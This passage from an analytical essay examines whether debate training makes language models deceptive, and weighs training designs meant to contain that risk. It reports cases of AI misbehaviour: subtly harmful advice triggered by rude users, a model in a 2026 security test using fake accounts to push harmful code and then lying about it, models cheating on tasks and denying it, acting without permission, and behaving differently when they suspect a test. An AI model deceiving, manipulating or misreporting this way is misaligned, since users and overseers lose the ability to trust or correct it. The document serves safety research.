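Even if debate training leaves a model's beliefs unchanged, the way it behaves in debates could carry over to other conversations. In *Story Imprinting*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories about people asking for help. In 100 of them, a helpful character who is insulted switches to subtly harmful advice while staying friendly. In later conversations about unrelated subjects, the model gave harmful advice 16% of the time when the user became rude and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained without those 100 stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

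The assistant picked up habits more readily from characters like itself. When helpful characters had the odd habit of talking about bees and dismissive ones talked about crows, the assistant tended to talk about bees. When prompted to be dismissive, it favoured crows.

A debater resembles the assistant in many ways. Its prompt calls it an intelligent AI, and it writes clear, well-organized prose that cites evidence. If the same effect applies to debates, a polite debater who misleads with genuine quotations is a greater risk than Kenton and colleagues' critic, whose capital letters and accusations make it less like the assistant. A judge that punishes crude bluffing would then improve the debates but leave the deceptive habits that transfer most easily to the assistant.

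The trigger transferred along with the habit, which is the result most relevant to whether the debate prompt contains deception. In a two-round debate, a model writes its second speech right after an opponent attacks its first, much as an assistant replies to a user who disputes its answer. A debate-trained assistant might be honest until someone tells it that it is wrong, and then defend its mistake with misleading evidence. This is a guess by analogy, since a character in a story is not the same as a role the model plays for reward, but it would be easy to test.

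### Training that can't get in

If the debate prompt keeps deception from spreading to chats, it will also keep later honesty training in chats from reaching debates, because the inner product of two gradients is the same in either order. In the mostly separate toy network, honesty training that lowered the log-odds of misleading by 4 in chats would lower them by only 0.04 in debates. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that an instruction tied to one set of questions could stop what a model learned on other questions from carrying over to that set.

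In real models, a prompt may separate behaviours less completely than this. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. With a prompt that recalled the coding tasks, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without the prompt. But models trained on a mixture containing 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time under the same prompt, so the later conversations seem to have suppressed most of the behaviour tied to the prompt, even though they never mentioned code.

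Reducing one of these dangers increases the other. If the overlap is large, debate training will affect everyday conversation, but testers have some chance of noticing and ordinary training can undo it. If the overlap is small, everyday conversation is largely unaffected, but the deception remains and can be triggered by whatever cues training happened to attach it to. Designers might then need to reward honesty not only under the debate prompts but also on everyday requests that put the model in nearly the same internal state as a debate.

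## How much deceptive skill models have before any debate training

Containing deception matters only if debate training gives a model something new to contain, and a sceptic can doubt that it does. Capable models can already argue for a wrong answer when asked, usually fluently. If a model can lie well on request, learning to win debates should make it only slightly better at deceiving. On this argument, the important question is whether debate training makes the model more inclined to deceive, or easier to turn into a deceiver.

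There is a simple reason to worry more about inclination than skill. When nobody has asked for a lie, the share of conversations in which a model successfully misleads someone is

d × c

where d is how often it tries and c is how often an attempt works. Suppose it tries once in 10,000 conversations and succeeds half the time. Perfect skill would only double the harm, but trying once in 100 conversations would multiply it by a hundred.

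This reasoning assumes that before debate training, a model's c is already high and its d is very low. The evidence for both assumptions is weaker than the argument requires.

### Measuring what training adds

If a debate-trained model misleads 3% of its users, that is alarming, but it is no evidence against debate if the same model misled 3% of them before. The added risk is a difference:

Δ = (score after debate training) − (score of the same model before it)

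The change from debate training (Δ) needs to be measured separately for competence at deception, disposition to deceive, and the effort needed to elicit deception. For effort, a negative Δ is the bad result, because it means deception has become easier to elicit. The effort also depends on the behaviour: one sentence is enough to get a persuasive essay for a false claim, but it may take much more to make a model lie to a reader who expects the truth.

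To measure competence, the scores before and after training should come from the same judge and the same opponent, since in self-play the opponent improves too. The untrained model should also be tested with a carefully chosen prompt. Suppose it wins 20% of debates when arguing for wrong answers with a plain prompt and 32% with a carefully chosen one, while the trained model wins 36% (invented figures). Training appears to add 16 points over the plain prompt, but better prompting alone adds 12 of those, so training mostly made an existing skill easier to elicit.

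Small changes in disposition are easy to miss. If a model misleads in 2.0% of conversations before training and 2.4% after, the rate has risen by a fifth. A test with 1,000 conversations for each version could fail to detect this, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.66 percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points would take about 11,000 conversations for each version.

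### What prompting achieved in 2024

Khan and colleagues measured how well models could debate with prompting alone, using the same kind of short-story question as Arnesen and colleagues. For the main results, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade. The table gives the judges' accuracy.

| Judge | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
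| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The false side therefore won 24% of debates before the model judge and 12% before people. The consultancy figures average over consultants defending right and wrong answers in equal numbers. If the judge accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, then

accuracy = ½t + ½(1 − f), so t − f = 2 × accuracy − 1

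With the model judge, a consultant defending the right answer was only 8 percentage points more likely to succeed than one defending the wrong answer. With human judges, the gap was 56 points. So a 2024 model without debate training could already argue for falsehoods almost as effectively as for truths when the judge was another model and no opponent argued back. This is good evidence for the deflationary argument, but only for judges that are fairly easy to persuade.

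Even the 12% may overstate how well the models could lie. Khan and colleagues read the debates that people had judged wrongly and found that the most common cause was a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater chose poor quotations.

In debates, choosing among more drafts helped the more persuasive models more when they defended the right answer, but in consultancy it helped them more when they defended the wrong one. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training on human approval had already made the models good advocates for correct answers and poor ones for incorrect answers. Searching for persuasive drafts could then help the incorrect side more by letting the model explore deceptive approaches.

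This search didn't change any weights, so the model could already produce whatever it found. If a tactic appears in a share p of drafts, the chance that at least one of 16 contains it is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

A tactic that appears in 1% of drafts turns up in about 15% of such searches. Models can therefore have deceptive skills that they rarely use, and a test that samples one answer per question will mostly miss them.

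These win rates are also dated. Khan and colleagues found that the choice of underlying model was the best predictor of persuasiveness, which suggests that current models start out more persuasive. In their debates, a program also marked which quotations really came from the story, a constraint that most users can't impose. Without it, the researchers note, a debater could invent a version of events in which its answer was right.

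### Arguing against its own view

A debater who defends a wrong answer may believe it, so win rates for the false side don't measure lying directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to separate lying from sincere error by measuring models' beliefs before the debate. They asked four models 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its position when the question was reworded.

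The researchers next told each model to persuade a judge, described the judge, and let the model choose its side. The description always conflicted with the model's own view. For instance, a model that had put duty ahead of retribution was told that its judge was vindictive and liked vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour. They rarely switched sides when they had no description of the judge.

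These models argued against their beliefs without being told to and without any debate training. A debater free to choose its side might learn to do the same, so such behaviour in a trained debater should not all be attributed to training. But the questions were matters of opinion, and choosing a case to suit an audience is very different from asserting something one knows to be false. The models might have been less willing to switch sides if the judge had been mistaken about a fact.

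Having an opponent didn't reliably discourage models from abandoning their own views. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so more often when they argued alone, but the two OpenAI models did so more often in debates.

Carro and colleagues conclude that models need no fine-tuning for dishonesty to defend positions they don't hold, which is essentially the deflationary argument's first premise. The models won less often when defending such positions, though their arguments tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. The judge reached the same verdict on a question in 78% to 86% of repeats, whoever was arguing, so its own leanings probably decided many outcomes.

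Lying takes effort for people, and practice reduces that effort. It is unknown whether anything similar happens in language models. If it does, debate training would give a model a lot of practice, which should shrink the gap between its sincere and insincere arguments.

### How much depends on the listener

Whether an argument persuades can depend on the listener. In *Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025), two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a claim, and a third copy rated its agreement with the claim from −10 to 10 before and after the debate. Some claims were misinformation and others were deliberate nonsense, such as that drawing circles is much healthier than drawing triangles.

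The average shift was 0.28 points for Qwen2-72B, 2.49 for GPT-4 and 8.82 for the smaller of two Llama models. Rewording the question without any debate moved Qwen2-72B by 0.41 points and the small Llama by 0.34. Since each model was both speaker and listener, a large shift could mean that the speakers were persuasive or that the listener was easily swayed. The second explanation is much more likely for the small Llama.

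Rennard and colleagues also ran debates in which they instructed the copy defending the model's original opinion to argue badly. Mistral Large's opinion shift rose from 1.85 to 4.79 points. Competent opposition evidently made that model harder to persuade, although the study measured changes of opinion, not whether the new opinion was true.

People seem to vary similarly. As mentioned earlier, false claims from AI models do relatively worse with people who are already sure of the truth. Together with the 56-point gap that Khan and colleagues found, this suggests that models can already mislead people who know little about a subject and hear only one side. Debate training still has a lot of room to improve models' ability to mislead people who know something about the subject or can hear an opponent.

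### Deception that nobody requested

The deflationary argument also assumes that models seldom deceive unless someone asks them to. Two incidents in 2026 make this harder to accept.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran hacking exercises on simulated networks, and some models acted against real people outside those networks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to accept harmful code. When a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an honest mistake and pretended to have fixed it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The attempt failed, and AISI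 (2026) says it caused no real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

Nine runs in 43 isn't an estimate of how often the model deceives people in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the usual safeguards against hacking. Some exercises also contained errors that made the intended solution unavailable, so the model couldn't complete them by permitted means.

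The follow-up experiments are more informative about the model's disposition. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. They stopped the model just before it submitted the harmful code and edited its progress summary to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

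As the evidence mounted, the model more often answered correctly that continuing would harm a real person. But when Järviniemi and colleagues let it continue, it did so in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they compared frequently took actions that the models themselves, when asked, said would cause harm. The researchers suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they didn't examine this.

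Because of that gap, a questionnaire about honesty given before and after debate training could show no change even if the model became more deceptive in its work. Asking the model about its past conduct may be no better. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in another AISI test cheated on hacking tasks and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

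Behavioural tests can also mislead, because models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Newer models attacked far less often in the follow-up tests. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they suspected they were being tested. A judge evaluates a debater throughout its training. If this made the debater quicker to suspect a test, its score might improve after debate training without any improvement in ordinary use.

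The other incident happened in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a step towards the right measure, but successive models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why one is more deceptive.

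None of these accounts attributes the deception to debate training, so if a debate-trained model misreported its work, that alone would be weak evidence against debate. The incidents also weaken the case for ignoring how skilled models are at deception. Improving that skill does little harm if a model almost never tries to deceive, but if it tries in one difficult task out of ten, raising its success rate from 50% to 80% means three more successful deceptions in every hundred such tasks.

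### What debate training could still add

A model that already lies fluently might not know how to beat a particular judge. The results of Arnesen and colleagues suggest that debate training can teach this skill. By the rough estimate made earlier, their training raised the false side's chance of winning against an unchanged opponent from 23% to as much as 59%. A gain this large is hard to reconcile with the claim that debate adds little competence, at least for a small model.

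However, much of what the model learned was to quote the story more, which also helps an honest debater. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critics learned bluffs against a weakened judge that were more clearly deceptive but also cruder. Both experiments used language models as judges, so they don't show whether the new skill would mislead people.

Reinforcement can also make a rare behaviour common without adding any skill. With the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting point, the ideal result of training is

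π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a deceptive tactic gets 0.3 more reward than the alternatives and β is 0.05, training multiplies its odds by e⁶, or about 400. A tactic that the model used once in 1,000 speeches would appear in about 29% of them after training. A tactic it already used in half its speeches could at most double in frequency.

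The published results fit this account well. Kenton and colleagues found that training made critic models concede much less often, and El and Zou found that rewarding persuasion made disinformation more common in one model's social media posts. Any of these models could presumably have written such things on request, so training changed how often they did it unprompted. This seems the most serious objection to the deflationary argument, though the evidence on debate training comes entirely from how models behave within debates.

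A third possibility is that small models gain much more from debate training than large ones, in which case early experiments would exaggerate the danger for the models that matter most. Arnesen and colleagues' small model became much better at winning, while the most striking change in Kenton and colleagues' stronger model was in its critic's behavior. One would expect this pattern if capable models have less to learn about arguing, but the two experiments also differed in task, judge and training method, so they can't isolate the effect of size.

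If it does hold, the deflationary argument gets stronger for competence as models improve, but not for disposition, because a more capable debater can more often detect that the answer it has to defend is wrong.

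## Separate models, pools of opponents and unequal roles

If training a model to win with falsehoods is harmful, designers could train a separate model to do it. One model would always defend the true answer and the other a false one, and the designers would delete the second model after training. But assigning sides this way requires knowing the right answer to every training question, and debate is meant to train models on questions where nobody knows it. Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer who had the answers could train on them directly.

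### Dividing the sides without an answer key

Without labels showing which answer is correct, a trainer can only assign sides at random, so two separate models would each defend the wrong answer about half the time. In 1,000 debates with one speech per side, a single model arguing both sides would learn from 1,000 speeches for wrong answers, while two models would learn from about 500 each. But each would also get half as much practice overall, so training both to the single model's standard would probably take twice as many debates. By then, each would have argued for about as many wrong answers as the single model did.

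Designers can find out what a model believes more easily than what is true, so they could ask it for its answer before each debate, always have it defend that answer, and leave the other answer to a second model. If it were as accurate as the model in the open debates of 2024, it would still argue for a falsehood on 12% to 29% of questions, but these would at least begin as honest mistakes. The model might stop being honest if its opponent produced a decisive quotation, because it would then have reason to think it was wrong but would still get more reward for explaining the quotation away than for conceding. The 2024 experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

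A trainer can also manufacture labels. *SPC* (2025) trains a "sneaky generator" to plant mistakes in solutions and a critic to find them. The critic sees planted mistakes mixed with correct steps from correct solutions, and earns reward for telling them apart. It therefore learns to detect deception without practicing it. But the trainer has to start from solutions known to be correct and check that each planted step affects how often a model reaches the right answer, so the method suits mathematics much better than policy reports. A critic trained on planted mistakes may also miss the kinds that models make unintentionally.

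### A critic that designers throw away

In a proposer-critic debate, the trainer can separate the models by speaker, without knowing who is right. Alice and Bob start as two copies of one model, and each copy learns only from its own turns. Kenton and colleagues already compute each update from a single turn and treat the earlier turns as fixed context, so splitting the weights would change their method very little. The designers would then deploy Alice and delete Bob, so the deployed weights would not include any update that rewarded one of Bob's bluffs.

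Using separate models doubles the memory needed. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers could sometimes run the whole debate after training to catch undesirable behaviour, which they couldn't do if they had deleted Bob, the critic.

Even when Alice and Bob are separate models, Alice can learn to mislead, because it earns reward whenever it convinces the judge of a wrong answer. Suppose that a problem is too hard for Alice and that all four of its sampled solutions are wrong. The judge gives them 0, 0, 1 and 3 of its eight votes, so their rewards are 0, 0, 0.125 and 0.375, with an average of 0.125. The update makes the last solution more likely because it was the most convincing of the four. The Alice that trained with no critic learned to impersonate the judge, though it had never played Bob's role. Using a separate critic therefore keeps Alice from picking up what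 Bob learns, but only a good critic can keep Alice from learning to mislead through its own rewards.

A separate Alice model would still learn, from training on rebuttals, to use the accusations and capital letters that worked on the weakened judge. In debates with three turns, Kenton and colleagues train one turn chosen at random, so two-thirds of the updates are Alice's and half of those are for rebuttals. Designers could avoid this problem by training the rebuttals in a third set of weights.

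*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides the work differently. Training a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow tends to make it less accurate, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee first train a solver purely for correctness. They then freeze it and train a second model, the translator, to turn its solutions into a form that is easy to check, so the pressure to satisfy the checker never affects the solver. In a debate, the equivalent would be an advocate that presents Alice's solution to the judge. However, training the solver requires an answer key, which brings back the original obstacle.

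### One base model with an adapter for each role

Designers can avoid most of the memory cost by giving each role an adapter. They leave the original weights W of a layer frozen and train a small correction to them:

W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Two roles can therefore share one large model, with a small adapter for each.

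*MADA-RL* (2026) trains separate adapters for models that generate answers and models that criticize them. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) does the same for web agents and the adversary that tries to hijack them with planted instructions. Each role continues from its own adapter, and the method never merges the adapters. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a system that swaps adapters in and out of a shared base model, so several agents can run on hardware that would normally hold only one full model.

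With separate adapters, the two roles share no trainable weights, so an update to Bob has no direct effect on Alice, and the inner product that measured leakage between prompts is exactly zero. Bob can still influence Alice indirectly by changing which of Alice's solutions win.

This seems to be the way to keep the critic's habits out of the deployed model that takes the fewest resources. Its main weakness is that a small adapter may learn less than a full network. Kenton and colleagues trained all of their model's weights, and nobody knows whether their results would hold with adapters. The critic's adapter is also a small file that makes the base model skilled at misleading, so designers would have to delete or guard it.

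### Whether separate weights train better

No published training run appears to compare shared and separate weights in a judged debate. Kenton and colleagues were concerned about interference between the roles, but they didn't test separate weights.

*Tool-R0* (2026) compares separate and shared weights in a different kind of self-play, where a Generator invents tasks that require software tools and a Solver attempts them. Average accuracy was 47.8% with separate weights and 30.4% with shared weights. The paper attributes this to the two roles pulling the weights in conflicting directions, so that the model keeps losing what it has learned in each. It adds that sharing works well in games like Go and poker, where both players do the same job. By that reasoning, sharing weights should do less harm in assigned-side debate than in proposer-critic debate.

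A 17-point loss is large, but sharing one network between roles doesn't always fail. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained one network both to attack a language model and to defend it. The researchers found that adjusting rewards separately for each role, much as Liu and colleagues did in their board and card games, was critical to learning from opposite rewards. The trained model was safe and rarely refused harmless requests, but its ordinary conversation could get worse without some extra training.

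That experiment is also mildly reassuring about deception, since a model that practised attacks was still safe after training. But the comparison with debate is loose, because the defender's reward directly taught the model to behave safely, while nothing in debate training directly teaches a model to be honest outside debates. None of these experiments measured how easily someone could get the trained model to do harm, so they are mainly evidence about how well models learn.

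### Frozen critics and pools of opponents

A designer who doesn't want to train a deceptive critic could use an existing model as the critic without training it further. The deployed model would then not be trained to play the critic. Kenton and colleagues did this in the preliminary runs mentioned earlier, where the critic brought no benefit.

Their blog post suggests a reason. They expect strong training against any fixed source of reward to find its flaws, however intelligent that source is. A frozen judge and a frozen critic together form one such source. Alice may need longer to find mistakes that get past both of them, but neither will adapt once Alice finds them.

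The outside critics in the experiment had their own weights and also didn't learn, so the result isn't evidence against separate weights alone. *Tool-R0* varied the two factors separately, and freezing the Generator lowered performance by only 6.2 points, much less than sharing weights did. The best guess is that a critic should keep learning but doesn't need to share weights with the proposer.

A pool of opponents is a compromise. Suppose one critic always misses a certain kind of algebra mistake. If Alice faces only that critic, the mistake always gets through. If she faces one of five critics at random and the other four catch it, the mistake gets through in only a fifth of debates. The pool helps only if the critics have different blind spots, and models that learned from similar text may well share many of them.

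Training against a pool of opponents is usually modeled on league training in games. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar trained against a league of separate networks, including earlier versions of its players and "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the main players. It played more often against opponents it struggled with than against those it could already beat. One way to favor harder opponents is to choose each with a probability proportional to (1 − w)², where w is the main player's win rate against that opponent. If Alice beats three old critics 90%, 70% and 40% of the time, this rule picks the third critic in 78% of debates.

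The analogy with StarCraft fails because the game's rules determine who wins, while a debate is decided by a judge that can be fooled. An exploiter may find it easier to fool the judge than to find a real mistake in Alice's work. If so, choosing the critics that beat Alice most often would select the best manipulators. Alice would still learn from the verdicts those critics obtain, even though their weights are separate.

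Pools are most useful when players cycle through strategies, forgetting how to beat ones they used to beat. Kenton and colleagues looked for cycling by pairing each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. They found no clear sign of it, and Bob seemed to stop improving after about the first quarter of training and Alice after about 40%. They compared versions only 5% of training apart, so they could have missed a slower cycle. Still, a designer would probably do better to start with one separate critic that keeps learning and add a pool if cycling appears.

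### A critic that is free to agree

Giving the critic separate weights determines which model picks up the critic's bad habits. Designers could also try to prevent these habits by letting the critic agree with a correct answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let their critics do this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

They scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages its F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting every solution. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all of them, its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 score is 0.75 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

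The table compares debate with a single consultant. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Checking, consultancy | Checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
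| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two changes are not. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. The last two pairs met neither of the earlier conditions for success. The critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions, and the judges checked less once they had a critic. These conditions are more a promising hypothesis than a rule, because there were only five pairs and the successful ones were also the most capable.

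For the three pairs that gained, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting wrong solutions is the mistake that would teach a proposer to mislead. The critics erred mostly by agreeing with bad solutions, and seldom invented objections to good ones. Kenton and colleagues' trained critics had the opposite problem. The critics in the table had no such training, though, and what happened with the "Honest Broker" prompt suggests that telling a critic it may agree is not enough once rewards are involved.

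The reward itself would have to make agreement worthwhile. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes scoring each exchange so that the winner gains 1 point and the loser loses 2. If conceding costs nothing, a debater whose false argument would succeed with probability w should expect

w − 2(1 − w) = 3w − 2

The expected score for lying is positive only if w, the false side's chance of success, is above two-thirds. In Arnesen and colleagues' debates, the false side's success rate was 23%. At that rate, a debater would lose 1.31 points on average by lying, so it should concede. Under the usual scoring, it would average 0.23 points for arguing and get none for conceding. The points also add up over the debate, so a debater that has told one lie has no reason to defend it with another.

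A judge that accepts two-thirds of lies would still reward lying, and the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment may have been close to that. The rule also discourages some honest criticism. A critic whose valid but subtle objection convinces the judge 60% of the time would lose 0.2 points on average, so it would do better to let the mistake pass. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary debates that allowed draws also did no better than training Alice alone, but they don't describe the rules.

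*Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) removes the conflict between the models, so neither gains by misleading the other. It trains a generator and a critic, with separate weights, on questions about images. For each question, both models judge which of two answers people preferred, and both earn reward for being right. The critic earns a bonus for correcting its own mistake after reading the generator's view, and if the critic abandons a correct judgement, both can lose reward. The generators became better at both judging and writing answers. However, the training required 39,369 pairs of answers with known preferences, so the method doesn't help where such labels are missing.

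### An estimator instead of a critic

Prover-estimator debate, described earlier, gives the critic less to lie about. The critic, Bob, only assigns probabilities to Alice's smaller claims, and doesn't have to find the mistake or explain it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large change to a computer program. Alice might say that a particular function handles empty files correctly, and Bob gives this a probability p. In the last round, a human checks the claim, and Alice's reward is

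s · (o − p)

Here o is 1 if the human finds the claim true and 0 otherwise, and s is +1 if Alice said p was too low and −1 if she said it was too high. Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's. Suppose claims like this one are true 70% of the time. If Bob says 0.7, Alice gains nothing on average by objecting in either direction. If Bob bluffs and says 0.2, Alice says this is too low and gains 0.5 on average, which is the size of Bob's error.

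Earlier rounds check that Bob is consistent. If Bob assigns a low probability to the whole program being correct but high probabilities to smaller claims that would together prove it correct, Alice wins the difference. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ measures how sensitive the main claim is to errors in the smaller ones. Bob can lie for several rounds, but an honest Alice eventually wins back more than it has lost.

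This looks like the most promising of the unequal designs for dealing with deceptive personas. Bob, the estimator, practises giving probabilities that Alice can't improve on, rather than practising persuasion as the critic in an ordinary debate does. Even if the two roles shared weights, Bob's training would probably do Alice little harm. However, Alice still writes arguments, and Bob learns to predict the human's verdicts, which may be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error and information that debaters might hide in the smaller claims among the problems still to solve.

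The theory also requires a lot of computation. The amount it allows Bob grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The reward for honesty can also be small. With ρ = 4 and two rounds of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average of only 1/64. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Beth Barnes praised the technical work but doubted that it should much change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are.

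### A first attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator on questions about long stories. Each started as a copy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model and had its own weights. Larger commercial models acted as the final judge. The estimator trained after every batch of debates to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. The prover trained after every fifth batch, so it received only about 20 updates in 100 batches.

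Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the model hardly changed during training. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator answered close to 50% every time.

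Guan and Hou conclude that the failure comes from a structural mismatch between what the rules of the game reward and what training can teach, not from the small scale. But they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the likely causes, and this second explanation fits the results better. The prover barely changed, so it can't have learned to exploit the estimator, and the experiment included no deliberately obfuscated arguments. The experiment is good evidence that the method is hard to get working with small models, but it provides little evidence about the method's incentives or about whether separate weights keep a model honest.

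### What a separate opponent might lack

Separate models can become unequal in strength because they lose the automatic matching that *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) attributes to shared weights. In *SPC*, the first sneaky generator was weaker than the first critic, which made the games lopsided. The models improved more when the games were balanced. Arnesen and colleagues expect better debaters to produce better verdicts only if the debaters' ability to refute arguments keeps pace with their ability to make them.

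A trainer can correct some of this by giving the weaker model more updates. It also isn't clear how closely matched the debaters have to be. The symmetry argument requires equal debaters, but in Elasky and colleagues' experiments the important comparison was between the critic and the judge.

Separate models don't share what they learn in training. If Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic, start as copies of one model, they know the same things at first. But Alice then learns mathematics by solving problems, while Bob learns only by attacking solutions, so Bob may eventually be unable to follow Alice's best work. A single model playing both roles would have learned from both kinds of practice. On the other hand, a critic with different knowledge may notice errors that a copy would miss. *MADA-RL* trains each of its agents on different questions so that they will specialize.

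Designers might be able to keep most of the shared knowledge without sharing the bad habits by training Alice's full weights as usual and building Bob as an adapter on top of Alice's latest version. Bob would inherit whatever Alice learned, but Bob's training would not change Alice's weights. Because the two would share most of their weights, Bob might still be able to read Alice's internal activity, as Irving and colleagues suggested. The adapter would need regular retraining as Alice's weights changed, and Alice could still learn to mislead the judge on its own. No published debate experiment appears to have tried this.
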